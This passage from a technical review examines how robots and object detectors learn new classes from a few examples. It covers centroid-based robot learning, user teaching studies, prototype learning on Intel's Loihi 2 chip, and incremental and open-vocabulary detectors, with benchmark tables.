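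Yin and colleagues' 79.0% suggests a much larger effect. Their system had only five base classes, yet it finished about 20 points above systems that had 60. Its backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, its generator was pretrained on 400 million images from the web, and its picture selection relied on CLIP. With so few base classes, nearly everything it had learned about how objects look in general must have come from those three sources. The pretrained backbone made a good result possible but did not guarantee one, since TEEN and several other methods with the same backbone ended below 10% in that comparison.

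For a home robot, this is partly a fair advantage, because its maker would certainly use a pretrained backbone, which may already separate mugs from bowls. A score on familiar classes is therefore a reasonable guide to how well the robot would learn an unusual mug, but a poor guide to how well it would learn a kind of object missing from the pretraining data. To measure that, a test would have to keep some classes out of pretraining or use products that came on the market after the pretraining images were collected.

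## Robots that are shown household objects one at a time

A home robot has to work from its own camera's pictures, and its owner decides which objects to show it, how often, and under what names. Two lines of research come fairly close to this situation. In one, a person puts objects in front of a robot and types in their names. In the other, Intel's low-power Loihi 2 chip learns objects from video recorded by a robot's camera. Both freeze the backbone and store points in feature space, like the nearest-prototype classifiers of the image benchmarks, but allow several points per class.

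### Several centroids per class

A single average works badly for a class whose members look different, because the average of a tin mug and a glass one may resemble neither. In *Tell me what this is*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) therefore let the number of stored points depend on how much a class's photographs vary. A person put an object on the table and typed its name, and a Baxter robot photographed the object with the camera in its hand. Each photograph counted as one shot. Ayub and Wagner did not film the objects because a video can supply hundreds or thousands of images, which they thought contrary to the spirit of few-shot learning.

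Their method is called centroid-based concept learning (CBCL). Its backbone is a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen. From the backbone's features, the method forms clusters for each class separately:

1. The features of the first photograph become the class's first centroid, the center of a cluster.
2. For each further photograph, the method finds the nearest centroid of the same class.
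3. If the distance is below a threshold D, the photograph joins that cluster, and the centroid moves to the average of its members.
4. If the distance is above D, the photograph becomes a new centroid.

Suppose photographs had only one feature, three pictures of mugs had the values 0, 4 and 8, and D were 5. The second picture joins the first picture's cluster and moves the centroid to 2. The third is 6 away from that centroid, so it starts a new cluster. In the reverse order, the centroids are 6 and 0 instead of 2 and 8, so the result depends somewhat on the order in which the owner shows the mugs.

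To label a new image, CBCL finds the n nearest centroids across all classes and adds 1/distance to the score of each one's class. If the three nearest are a mug centroid at distance 2 and two bowl centroids at distances 3 and 4, the mug scores 0.50 and the bowl scores 0.33 + 0.25 = 0.58. CBCL therefore labels the image "bowl", even though the nearest centroid is a mug centroid.

Ayub and Wagner taught a robot 22 classes of household objects, one or two per session, from five or ten photographs of each class. After each session they tested it on every class it had been taught so far. Its average accuracy over the sessions was at most 1.1 percentage points below that of a classifier retrained each time on all the photographs so far. After learning all 22 classes, it still classified about 90% of the test objects correctly.

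That figure may somewhat overstate the robot's performance. Each class had 15 objects, with two photographs of each object, and the paper describes splitting the photographs at random. The robot could therefore have trained on one picture of a toothpaste tube and been tested on the other picture of it.

In a practical trial, the robot had to clear objects of one named class from a table with six objects on it. It had learned each class from five photographs. The software that finds objects in the image missed 20% of the objects, and CBCL mislabeled 12.5%. The robot picked up everything it had recognized, using a suction gripper and suction points that the researchers had preset. Finding, labeling and moving one object took 51 seconds.

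### F-SIOL-310: testing on objects the robot has never seen

A year later the same researchers published *F-SIOL-310* (Ayub and Wagner, 2021), a dataset that avoids this overlap because no object appears in both the training set and the test set. It contains 620 photographs of 310 objects in 22 classes, including combs, forks, lipsticks, mugs and spatulas, with 11 to 17 objects per class. The Baxter photographed each object from two views. Some objects are small or transparent, and the table has stains. Since there are only two photographs of each mug, five training photographs show at least three different mugs, and the robot is tested on other mugs.

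This test is harder than many owners would ask for, since a household may have only one mug that matters, but it is the right test for a robot that should hang up any mug it is handed.

In the benchmark, the robot learns two classes per session over 11 sessions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the sessions, for CBCL and for a classifier that trains on all photographs so far, with three frozen backbones:

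| Backbone | CBCL, 5 shots | All photographs, 5 shots | CBCL, 10 shots | All photographs, 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80.6% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| VGG16 | 78.1% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| ResNet50 | 85.3% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 90.3% |

Plain further training averaged between 18% and 25%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, did no better. Even iCaRL, a replay method that could keep every old photograph, reached only 19% to 38%. The classifier in the table had the same photographs as iCaRL but kept the backbone fixed, so iCaRL probably did poorly because it retrained the whole network on so few images.

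These averages include the easy early sessions. After all 22 classes, CBCL with a ResNet18 backbone was right about 70% of the time, about nine points below the classifier trained on everything. Ayub and Wagner conclude that the problem is far from solved. Their first experiment reached 90% with the stronger ResNet50, so the new objects alone don't explain the drop.

CBCL's performance also depends on how its backbone was pretrained. It dropped by about 12 points when the researchers pretrained the backbone on CIFAR100 instead of the much larger ImageNet. ImageNet's classes include coffee mugs, lipsticks and computer mice, so the network pretrained on it had already seen some of these kinds of household objects.

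### When ordinary users do the teaching

In all these experiments the researchers took or arranged the pictures themselves. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) instead asked 60 students to teach a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot. Each student taught it 25 objects, five in each of five sessions that were usually about a week apart. The students named the objects on a tablet and saved as many pictures as they liked, on average between four and five per object. Then they put objects on the table and named one for the robot to point to.

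Each participant got one of three learning methods, without choosing it. One group's robot used CBCL. Another's trained a pretrained network only on the current session's pictures, and the third's retrained on all pictures so far. The approximate accuracies were:

| Method | Session 1 | Session 2 | Sessions 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures only | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| CBCL | 50% | 50% | 50% |
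| All pictures so far | 60% | 60% | 45% |

With CBCL, accuracy did not collapse as it did with plain further training. But CBCL was still wrong half the time even in the first session, when the robot had only five objects to learn and nothing to forget. Earlier tests on fixed datasets or with experimenters as teachers had given over 90% accuracy. Ayub and colleagues attribute the gap to the way users teach. That is plausible, but no expert taught the same robot under the same conditions. The study therefore can't separate the effect of poor pictures from other causes, such as errors in cropping the objects out of the camera image.

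These accuracies also only roughly measure how well the robots remembered old objects, because the participants chose which objects to test. In later sessions, many people whose robot forgot old objects tested it mostly on new ones, which raised its score. CBCL could also have forgotten some old objects while its accuracy stayed at 50%.

Users' trust in the robot that forgot earlier objects fell from 2.5 to 1.5 on a five-point scale between the first and last sessions. Averaged over all sessions, trust was 2.9 for CBCL and 2.7 for full retraining, so users didn't trust either very much. CBCL also finished learning in under a second in the fifth session, while full retraining took 20 to 30 seconds.

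In a companion paper, *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) found that no object got the same name from all 40 users, who were probably the same people as in two of these groups. The apple had three different names and the red cup had 14. One person called the stapler "The Better Robot". Ten people gave the same name to at least two different objects, for example "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug in successive sessions.

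Image benchmarks don't allow a name to be reused across sessions, since each class appears in only one. A user who reuses "cup" in effect gives the robot a little replay, and Ayub and colleagues noticed that this helped the method that was prone to forgetting. A cluster method can also store the three cups as separate centroids under one name. The main difficulty arises when the user asks for "the cup" and all three are on the table.

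Eighteen of the 40 users retaught an object in the same session after the robot got it wrong, but only six ever retaught an object from an earlier session. (The paper's discussion gives 45% for objects from earlier sessions, but that is the share for the same session.) So users are likely to correct some of a robot's fresh mistakes but give it little help with things it has forgotten.

By the fifth session, users with programming experience were showing the robot that forgot earlier objects more than 11 pictures per object, compared with about three from other users, but their robots were no more accurate. The method trained only on the new objects, so extra pictures of those did not help the robot recognize earlier ones.

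All the participants were students aged 18 to 37, and the sessions took place in a laboratory, so older users at home may well teach differently.

### Robots that choose what to ask about

If users will supply only a few pictures, it makes sense for the robot to ask for the most useful ones. McClurg, Ayub and colleagues (2023), in *Active Class Selection for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, built such a system, FIASco, on a later version of CBCL. The clusters already contain the statistics it needs. The researchers compared four rules for choosing the next class:

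- the class with the fewest pictures
- the class with the fewest pictures per cluster
- the class whose clusters scatter least, because new pictures should add little noise
- the class whose clusters scatter most, because the robot is least certain of it

They first tested these rules in the video game Minecraft. A simulated robot searched four buildings full of containers, each representing a class of real photographs, and received five to nine pictures whenever it reached a container. The simplest rule, asking about the class with the fewest pictures, worked best, with an average accuracy of 44.2% on CIFAR100 and 63.4% on a set of grocery photographs. A conventional classifier that retrained on all its pictures and chose classes at random scored 3.7 and 5.3 points lower, respectively.

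The advantage almost disappeared on a real robot. A Pepper robot made 60 requests among 41 kinds of groceries and received ten pictures each time, or about 15 per class. FIASco averaged 60.7%, only 0.4 points above the conventional classifier with random choice. This time the best rule was to ask about the class with the most scatter. McClurg and colleagues suspect that the robot's navigation reduced the advantage. The simulated robot reconsidered its goal at every step, while Pepper looked around once and then followed a fixed path, ignoring whatever it passed.

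These comparisons also change both the learning method and the rule for asking questions, so the gains do not all come from better questions. The accuracy includes classes the robot has not met yet, so it measures how fast the robot learns its surroundings. The researchers did not separately measure how well the robot remembered earlier classes.

### Prototypes that become harder to change

CBCL does not learn from classification errors. If an image of a bowl is nearest to a mug centroid, that centroid stays where it is. *Continual Learning for Autonomous Robots* (Hajizada, Swaminathan and Sandamirskaya, 2024) introduced Continually Learning Prototypes (CLP), which does learn from its errors. CLP processes one video frame at a time, uses each frame once, and stores no old images.

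CLP scales every feature list x and every prototype w to length 1, so that only their directions matter. The similarity y = w · x is then 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each frame, the most similar prototype wins and its label is the prediction. Only the winner changes:

w ← (w + α·r·x) / ‖w + α·r·x‖

Here r is +1 if the prediction was right, which turns the prototype toward the frame, and −1 if it was wrong, which turns it away. The division restores the length to 1.

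Each prototype has its own learning rate α, so that reliable prototypes become stable while unreliable ones can still change. The rate equals 1/g, where g is a "goodness" score that starts at 1, rises by 1 with each correct prediction, and falls by 1 with each error, though never below 1. Suppose a frame has a similarity of 0.8 to the winning prototype, which puts them 37 degrees apart. If the prototype's score is 2, it turns 12 degrees toward the frame after a correct prediction or 27 degrees away after an error. If its score is 10, it turns only three or four degrees either way.

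If no prototype's similarity to a frame reaches a set threshold, CLP treats the frame as unfamiliar and stores it as a new prototype. The distance threshold in CBCL works similarly, except that CLP compares the frame with the prototypes of every class.

The same mechanism lets a robot collect unknown objects first and ask for their names later. Hajizada and colleagues trained CLP on 20 labeled classes and then showed it 20 new ones without labels. Afterwards they gave each new prototype the label of the frame that had created it. Accuracy on the new classes was 65% with five video clips per class and 76% with ten. Accuracy on the original 20 stayed at about 99%, falling by at most 0.3 points.

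The drawback is that the owner could face many questions. CLP created 193 new prototypes from five clips per class and 292 from ten. If the owner had to name each one, they would answer roughly ten to fifteen questions per class.

### The version on the chip

Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, meaning its processing units imitate neurons that exchange brief signals called spikes. Each unit sits next to the memory that holds its weights, which saves the energy of moving data. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2026) adapted CLP to this hardware.

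On the chip, each prototype belongs to one neuron. The neuron's voltage starts at the prototype's similarity to the frame and rises by the same amount at every time step until the neuron fires. The first neuron to fire is the winner, and its spike resets the others. For example, if neurons fire at a voltage of 1 and gain 0.025 per step, a neuron that starts at 0.90 fires after 4 steps and one that starts at 0.80 fires after 8. If the limit is 11 steps, a neuron that starts at 0.70 is too late, because it needs 12. When no neuron fires within the limit, the chip stores the frame as a new prototype.

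CLP's update rule was a worse fit. Dividing by the length of w requires all 1,280 weights at once, but each connection on the chip can use only local values. The researchers therefore approximated the division. If w and x have length 1, the squared length of the updated prototype is

‖w + α·r·x‖² = 1 + 2·α·r·y + α²

For small α, the length itself is about 1 + α·r·y. Dividing by this and dropping terms in α² leaves

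w ← w + α·r·(x − y·w)

Each weight now needs only its own value, its own input, and the signals y and r. But when r is −1, a prototype that is slightly too long grows with every error. The final rule removes the sign from the second term:

w ← w + α·(r·x − |r|·y·w)

Now the second term always shrinks the weights. An error leaves the prototype a little short, and later correct predictions restore its length.

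So far, this full rule has run only in simulation. Because of software limits, the chip stores each prototype once and never updates it. The weights start at zero, so with α = 1 and r = +1 the rule copies the frame into them. If a prototype later gives a wrong label, the chip adds another prototype and leaves the faulty one unchanged. The published chip results therefore do not cover prototypes that move toward or away from an input, or that become harder to change.

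In emulation, storing prototypes once, without updating them, gave 56.9% accuracy after one clip per class, compared with 57.0% for the original CLP at the same similarity threshold. But it needed 242 prototypes instead of 127, so updating mainly saves memory. With the chip's 8-bit weights, updating would reduce accuracy, which was only 51.4% in simulation. Once a prototype's learning rate has dropped, most changes are smaller than the smallest step an 8-bit weight can take.

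### Results on OpenLORIS

The test data come from OpenLORIS, a collection of videos that robot-mounted cameras recorded in homes, offices and shopping malls. It contains 121 objects in 40 categories, with 36 clips of each object under varying light, clutter, distance and occlusion. Hajizada and colleagues used at most the first 60 frames of each clip. A frozen EfficientNet-B0, a compact network pretrained on ImageNet, turned each frame into 1,280 features. The researchers ran each experiment with three random class orders and averaged the results.

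A shot in this work is a whole video clip, so one shot per class provides up to 60 images and 25 shots provide up to 1,500, three times as many as each base class has in CIFAR100. Such similar frames are much less informative than independent photographs, but even so, only the one-shot test resembles few-shot learning.

In the one-shot test, the 40 categories arrived one after another. Forgetting, measured as the drop from a category's best accuracy to its final accuracy, was 0.11 for CLP and 0.13 for the chip version. It was 0.55 and 0.65 for two baselines that trained only a final layer, with no protection against forgetting. The chip version never changes old prototypes, so its forgetting must come from competition with new ones.

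For comparison, the researchers ran three other methods. The first keeps a single running average per class. The second, replay, stores 800 earlier samples and mixes 50 of them into every update. The third, streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA), keeps the class averages and a covariance matrix, a table shared by all classes that records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

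SLDA uses the covariance matrix to give less weight to differences in features that vary a lot within every class. Suppose brightness has a within-class variance of 100, a shape feature has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. With brightness listed first, the average mug is at (0, 0) and the average bowl is at (10, 3). An image at (8, 0.5) has a squared distance of 64.25 to the mug and 10.25 to the bowl, so an ordinary nearest-average rule would choose "bowl". SLDA divides each squared difference by the feature's variance, which changes the distances to 0.89 and 6.29, so it chooses "mug".

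The final accuracies were:

| Method | 1 clip per class | 25 clips per class |
|---|---|---|
| CLP, ordinary processor | 57.0% | 93.0% |
| CLP version on Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% |
| Replay | 55.1% | 90.8% |
| SLDA | 54.8% | 96.2% |
| One average per class | 53.1% | 84.5% |

With one clip, the methods were too close to rank, because each score varied by two to three points depending on the order of the classes. With 25 clips, SLDA was clearly best, and a single average per class was too crude. But every category appeared in the first of the 25 rounds, so the later rounds tested adaptation to new scenes and added no classes.

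The low scores after one clip are understandable, since a clip shows one object in one setting and the test includes other settings and often other objects. Ayub and Wagner still criticize OpenLORIS for using the same objects in training and testing, which is unavoidable for categories that contain only one object. This overlap makes a score of 90% easier to reach on OpenLORIS than on F-SIOL-310.

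### The cost of a learning step

A robot in service has to respond to a frame before anyone tells it the right answer. Hajizada and colleagues therefore measured costs by a test-then-train procedure, in which the system first predicts the label of each frame and then learns from the correct one. The measured time and energy cover both steps. The comparison machine was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots, and the table shows whichever of its two processors used less energy:

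| Method | Hardware | Time per step | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP version | Loihi 2 | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| CLP | Jetson, CPU | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| One average per class | Jetson, CPU | 0.73 ms | 4.84 mJ |
| Replay | Jetson, GPU | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA | Jetson, GPU | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

Loihi 2 used 341 times less energy than Replay, but part of that difference comes from the use of different algorithms. Against CLP on the Jetson's CPU, which is the fairer comparison, the chip used 70 times less energy and was only 1.6 times faster. The speed difference would hardly matter with a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. The chip performs more than six times as many operations as CLP on the Jetson, but it draws about 0.15 watts during the step, compared with 6.5 watts for the CPU.

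The measured network had room for 300 prototypes, enough for the one-clip test, but the researchers' emulation of the 25-clip test needed about 1,300. The chip does more computation when there are more prototype slots, so reaching the 90.0% accuracy probably takes more than 0.05 millijoules per step. In the layout used for the measurements, 1,300 prototypes would take up about 163 processor cores, more than the 128 on Loihi 2.

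The figures also exclude feature extraction, which ran on a separate conventional processor. On the Jetson, the backbone alone takes 4.8 milliseconds and 24 millijoules per frame above idle power, or 2.4 milliseconds and 6.7 millijoules in a compressed version. For a robot that now uses Replay on the Jetson's GPU, a learning step that used no energy would reduce the combined energy of feature extraction and learning by only 11% per frame, or 32% with the compressed backbone. In 2020, Ayub and Wagner's Baxter robot similarly needed about ten seconds to extract features from a photograph but only one second to learn the clusters.

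Learning takes this little computation only because the backbone stays frozen. In *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy is lost by freezing it. Their method stores a middle layer's outputs for old images and replays them, so the layers above can keep learning without running the old images through the earlier layers again. They tested it on 50 classes over 391 sessions, with 1,500 old examples stored. Final accuracy was 59.8% when only the last layer could learn, 72.2% with replay from a middle layer, and 77.3% with replay of whole images. Replay from the middle layer needed about a third of the computation that whole images did. The researchers also built a version for Android phones. But a typical session had 300 frames of a single object, so a robot with only five photographs might gain much less from unfreezing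 those layers.

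## Adding a class to a camera detector

Ayub and Wagner's Baxter robot needed separate software to find objects before it could label them. A detector finds and labels objects in one network. It is harder to teach than a classifier because it must handle any number of objects in an image, including ones its teacher did not label.

Suppose a street photograph shows four parked cars, six pedestrians and one electric scooter of a kind the detector doesn't know. An engineer draws a box around the scooter and labels it, but leaves the cars and pedestrians unlabeled because the detector already recognizes them. During training, the detector examines 100 regions of the image. Five show the scooter, 50 show a car or a pedestrian, and 45 show only road and buildings. Standard training treats everything outside a labeled box as background, so it trains the detector to label five regions "scooter" and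 the other 95 "background", including the 50 that show a car or a pedestrian.

A classifier trained only on mug pictures sees no examples of bowls, but the detector is wrongly trained to label cars as background. This effect is strongest for the cars it was most certain about. A common loss for a region is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the required label. A car region given a 1% probability of being background has a loss of 4.6, while a scooter region given a 10% probability of being a scooter has a loss of only 2.3.

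Unlabeled objects can outnumber labeled ones by far more than in this example. In *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Madan, Peri and colleagues (2023) built a training set of road images with ten labeled boxes per class. The images contained more than 550 cars, but only ten were labeled.

The detector must also place a box around each object, but new training seems to damage this ability less than the ability to label objects. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the parts of a standard detector and found that most forgetting occurred in the classifier, while the part that adjusts the boxes still worked well. *DCA* (2025) describes the same imbalance in a newer type of detector.

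Most early few-shot tests used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labeled classes. Sixty serve as base classes, and the other 20, which also occur in the older Pascal VOC collection, serve as novel classes. A shot is one labeled box. Detectors are scored by average precision (AP) on a scale of 0 to 100. COCO averages precision over several required overlaps between the predicted and labeled boxes, from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

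### Two feature spaces in one detector

Faster R-CNN, the usual detector in this early work, runs in stages. A backbone computes features for the whole image, and a proposal network identifies regions that may contain an object. Another layer computes features for each region, which a classifier uses to label the region and a regressor uses to adjust its box.

TFA, a few-shot detector from 2020, trained only the last layers and froze the rest. In *Incremental Few-Shot Object Detection for Robotics*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also let TFA's region features change, which raised AP on novel classes from 9.9 to 12.3 but lowered AP on base classes from 28.8 to 26.5.

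Their own detector therefore has two copies of the final stages. In the first copy, only the classifier weights added for new classes can change, so unlabeled cars in the new pictures cannot weaken the old-class weights. In the second, the last layer of region features, the classifier and the regressor can all change. Both copies propose boxes, and a final step removes duplicates.

Each new class starts from a prototype of its region features. To limit drift in the second copy, after each pass through the new pictures the method averages the current weights with those from the start of the pass. If seven passes each moved a weight by 1 in the same direction, the total movement would be 3.5 instead of 7. Averaging once at the end would also give 3.5 in this example, but repeated averaging worked somewhat better in the experiments.

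A companion paper, *Towards Generalized and Incremental Few-Shot Object Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), uses a stronger version. After every training step, it averages the weights with a fixed copy from the start of the session. If s is the length of a step and α is the share given to the fixed copy, the distance d from that copy changes as

d ← (1 − α) · (d + s)

and can never exceed (1 − α) · s / α. With α = 0.5, the limit is a single step, however long training lasts.

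According to the companion paper, classes from different sessions also get confused because the detector never learns to compare them. If one session teaches truck against car and a later one teaches bus against airplane, the detector is never trained to tell a truck from a bus. Storing old pictures would solve this, but the robot detector stores only region features from earlier few-shot classes. During training, it pushes new classes away from the old ones they most resemble, without using distillation.

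Li, Zhu and colleagues added the 20 novel COCO classes one at a time, so their test had 20 sessions. These are the scores after the last one:

| Method | Base AP, 5 shots | Novel AP, 5 shots | Base AP, 10 shots | Novel AP, 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 28.6 | 3.8 | 28.5 | 5.8 |
| TFA, frozen features | 28.8 | 4.5 | 28.7 | 6.2 |
| TFA, changing region features | 20.3 | 3.4 | 19.5 | 5.1 |
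| Two feature spaces, no other protection | 28.7 | 3.2 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| Full method | 28.8 | 6.3 | 28.7 | 8.6 |

Detection of the base classes hardly gets worse, but freezing alone achieves that too. The second feature space helped only after the researchers added weight averaging and class separation. Even then, an AP of 8.6 is very low for a robot that has to act on the detections.

Another design, LEAST, freezes less of the detector. In *Class-Incremental Few-Shot Object Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) freeze only the backbone and train the later stages, including the proposal network. They argue that the backbone's features are general and need no change, while the later stages depend more on the object class. To reduce forgetting, LEAST stores some old pictures, chosen to cover the different appearances of each base class. It also uses distillation, but computes the old network's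 outputs in advance so that the two networks need not run at the same time.

### Incremental-DETR

*Incremental-DETR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on a different detector, DETR, which uses a fixed number of slots instead of proposing regions and then classifying them. Each slot outputs either one box with a label or "no object". Training matches every labeled box to the slot that fits it best and teaches the remaining slots to output "no object". In the street photograph, only one slot would get the scooter as its target, and the slots that had correctly found cars would be trained to output "no object".

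During few-shot training, Dong and colleagues freeze the backbone, the transformer that fills the slots, and the part that places the boxes. They update only the classification layer and a projection layer that passes features from the backbone to the transformer.

The method prepares for new classes while the base data are still available. It uses selective search, an older algorithm that groups areas of similar color and texture into regions that might be objects. The best regions that do not overlap a labeled object are added to the base training as an extra class of unnamed objects, so the projection layer also learns to pass on features of unlabeled objects.

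When the scooter arrives, a frozen copy of the old detector provides two kinds of distillation:

- Outside the scooter's box, the new projection layer must produce nearly the same features as the old one. Inside the box it is free to change.
- The old detector labels the new picture. Where it finds a base class with a probability above 0.5 and no overlap with the scooter's box, the new detector must reproduce its class probabilities.

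The second kind directly addresses the unlabeled background by using the old detector's predictions for the cars as training targets. It stores no old pictures, only the old network.

In the few-shot test on COCO, the 20 novel classes arrive together:

| Incremental-DETR | Base AP | Novel AP | AP over all 80 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new classes | 36.9 | – | – |
| 1 shot | 29.4 | 1.9 | 22.5 |
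| 5 shots | 30.5 | 8.3 | 24.9 |
| 10 shots | 27.3 | 14.4 | 24.1 |

One example per class was nearly useless. Ten examples gave a higher novel AP than the robot detector's, but the two tests used different base networks and numbers of sessions. Base AP also fell by nearly ten points. A detector that kept its 36.9 AP on the 60 base classes and detected none of the new ones would average 27.7 over all 80, more than Incremental-DETR reached at any number of shots. Going from five shots to ten raised novel AP by 6.1 points but slightly lowered the overall score.

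Dong and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately with five shots. Simply training the whole network further gave only 0.1 AP on the base classes and 1.4 on the novel ones. Freezing most of the network raised these figures to 19.7 and 5.2. When the method also used the unnamed objects, distillation raised base AP from 16.3 to 30.5 but novel AP only from 8.0 to 8.3. Adding the unnamed objects to the rest of the method raised novel AP from 5.1 to 8.3 and left base AP almost unchanged.

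In the same paper, Dong and colleagues report much better results from one of their ordinary incremental experiments, which use COCO's training set. After learning 40 COCO classes and adding one more, the detector had 41.9 AP on the old classes, down from 44.8, and 29.2 on the new one. Plain further training on the new class reduced AP on the old classes to 15.6, so the method does limit forgetting when a single class is added. But the paper gives no shot count for this test, so the result doesn't show that the detector could learn the class from a handful of boxes.

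Both groups also used Pascal VOC images to teach their COCO detectors the 20 novel classes. Incremental-DETR scored 4.1 AP with one shot, 16.6 with five and 24.6 with ten. The robot detector scored 6.5 with five and 15.1 with ten. Pascal VOC contains none of the 60 base classes, so these results don't measure how well the detectors retained them.

### Detectors that know objects by name

The early detectors had to learn a new class entirely from its few boxes. Detectors pretrained on images paired with text, such as GLIP, Detic and Grounding DINO, may already be able to detect the object. They turn class names into lists of numbers and compare these with the features of each image region, so the name works like a prototype derived from language instead of photographs. A user can add "scooter" just by typing the word. Researchers call this zero-shot detection.

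This made the COCO test almost pointless for such systems. Madan and colleagues compared Grounding DINO, which had never trained on COCO images, with earlier few-shot detectors that had 30 examples of each novel class. Grounding DINO scored 48.3 AP over all classes, against 33.1 for DiGeo, the best earlier method. On the novel classes, Grounding DINO scored 54.3 and DiGeo 14.2.

The comparison is uneven because Grounding DINO's pretraining data probably contained many examples of the "novel" classes, which include cars and people. Its AP was higher on them than on the base classes. Older tests had a milder form of the same problem, since their detectors usually had backbones pretrained on ImageNet, which contains cats and sports cars. Madan and colleagues therefore propose allowing any pretraining data and testing whether a few examples can adapt the detector to a particular use.

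### A truck is not always a truck

For their own test, Madan and colleagues used nuImages, a collection of road photographs with 18 labeled classes. They divided the classes into three groups by how often each occurs in the full dataset. To make a K-shot training set, they repeatedly picked a class and an image at random and kept the image if it held no more than K objects of that class. They continued until each class had exactly K labeled boxes. Because the results depend heavily on which examples are picked, they drew three sets and averaged the results.

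A detector that has learned a class name from the web may still not draw boxes the way a dataset's annotators did. In nuImages, the box for a truck covers the cab, and the trailer is a separate class. The pretrained detector puts one box around the whole vehicle, which may count as wrong on the test. The nuImages box for a bicycle must include the rider, but the pretrained detector leaves the rider out.

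A few labeled examples can correct this because they show where the box ends. If the boxes in all five truck examples end behind the cab, a detector that predicts the whole vehicle makes the same error five times, and training can reduce it. Examples can also show whether a scooter's box should include the rider, which the word "scooter" does not specify. A car's planning software may need one box for both. Other class names describe very little, such as "pushable-pullable", which covers carts, wheelbarrows and garbage bins.

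The table compares different ways of using the class names and ten examples per class:

| Detector | How it uses names and examples | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFA, pretrained on COCO base classes | Fine-tuning | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Detic | Name only | 14.4 | 25.8 | 16.6 | 2.3 |
| Detic | Standard fine-tuning | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| Detic | Fine-tuning with background correction | 17.2 | 28.1 | 20.7 | 4.2 |
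| GLIP | Name only | 17.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 | 8.4 |
| GLIP | Tuning of the names' features | 19.4 | 22.2 | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| MQ-GLIP | Names and example pictures as input, no training | 21.4 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 10.3 |

Rare classes scored low even though every class had ten labeled boxes, so those classes are harder, appeared less in the pretraining data, or both. The ten examples per class raised scores by only a few points. Teams in a 2024 competition did much better. The winner, which did not publish its method, reached 45.4 AP overall and 20.2 on rare classes, and the runner-up reached 32.6 overall.

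Standard fine-tuning made Detic slightly worse at common classes than it had been with names alone. This is what one would expect from the unlabeled background, since cars and pedestrians appear unlabeled in most of the pictures. The correction that Madan and colleagues devised has three steps:

1. The pretrained detector first looks at the training image itself.
2. If its highest score for a class is below 20%, the method assumes the class is absent and uses the image as a negative example for it.
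3. If the detector does see a class that nobody labeled, such as the cars in the street photograph, training ignores that class in this image.

The correction therefore stops the detector from learning that unlabeled cars aren't cars, but it doesn't use them as positive examples. In a separate comparison, Detic scored 15.5 AP with standard fine-tuning and 16.7 with the correction. The score was 17.0 when training used exact knowledge of which classes were absent, and 18.5 when every object in the same images was labeled. Full labels helped most on common classes, where Detic scored 33.5 AP with them and 29.2 with the correction. An engineer adding a scooter class could therefore improve the detector considerably by labeling the cars too.

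The choice of examples can matter as much as the training method. For each class, Madan and colleagues picked the one of their three random sets that had performed best on separate test images. With five shots, this raised overall AP from 16.6 to 18.3 and AP on strollers from 13.1 to 18.5. The better stroller pictures were larger, sharper and less obstructed. With 30 shots, the overall gain almost disappeared. Finding the best set this way requires extra labeled images, but a teacher can choose clear pictures without them.

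### Classes missing from the web

Road scenes are fairly common on the web, so nuImages is a fairly easy test for web-trained detectors. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *Roboflow100-VL*, which has 564 classes across 100 datasets of images that include medical scans, factory defects and aerial views. They deliberately chose classes with unhelpful names, such as abbreviations, scientific terms, and "block" in the volleyball sense. Each dataset has ten labeled training boxes per class.

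Grounding DINO's zero-shot score was 49.2 on ODinW-13, an older set of 13 detection datasets, but only about 16 on Roboflow100-VL. On the medical images it was below 2. Fine-tuning on the ten examples worked best, and Grounding DINO beat detectors without text pretraining by more than 10%, so its pretraining seems to help even with objects it can't find by name.

Giving a model example pictures as input, without training it on them, was less useful here than on nuImages, where that approach had the best result among the openly available methods. Written instructions improved the detections of one multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL, but made those of another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, considerably worse. These general-purpose models have since improved at detection. According to *DetPO* (2026), they match specialists such as Grounding DINO on ODinW-13 but still do poorly on unusual classes without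 examples.

The scores on nuImages and Roboflow100-VL cover only the classes the detectors had just been taught. A detector that learned ten kinds of factory defect but could no longer detect dogs would get the same score as one that still could.

### What a few examples do to the other classes

In *Class-wise LoRA Anchoring for Continual Post-Training of Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect by adapting Grounding DINO to the 13 ODinW datasets one after another, then testing it on COCO using class names, without COCO training. The COCO score shows how much general ability remains, and the ODinW score is the average over all 13 datasets at the end of the sequence. The researchers used published figures for the older methods.

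| Method | COCO, 1 shot | ODinW, 1 shot | COCO, 10 shots | ODinW, 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.4 | 46.8 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| TFA | 18.8 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 46.6 |
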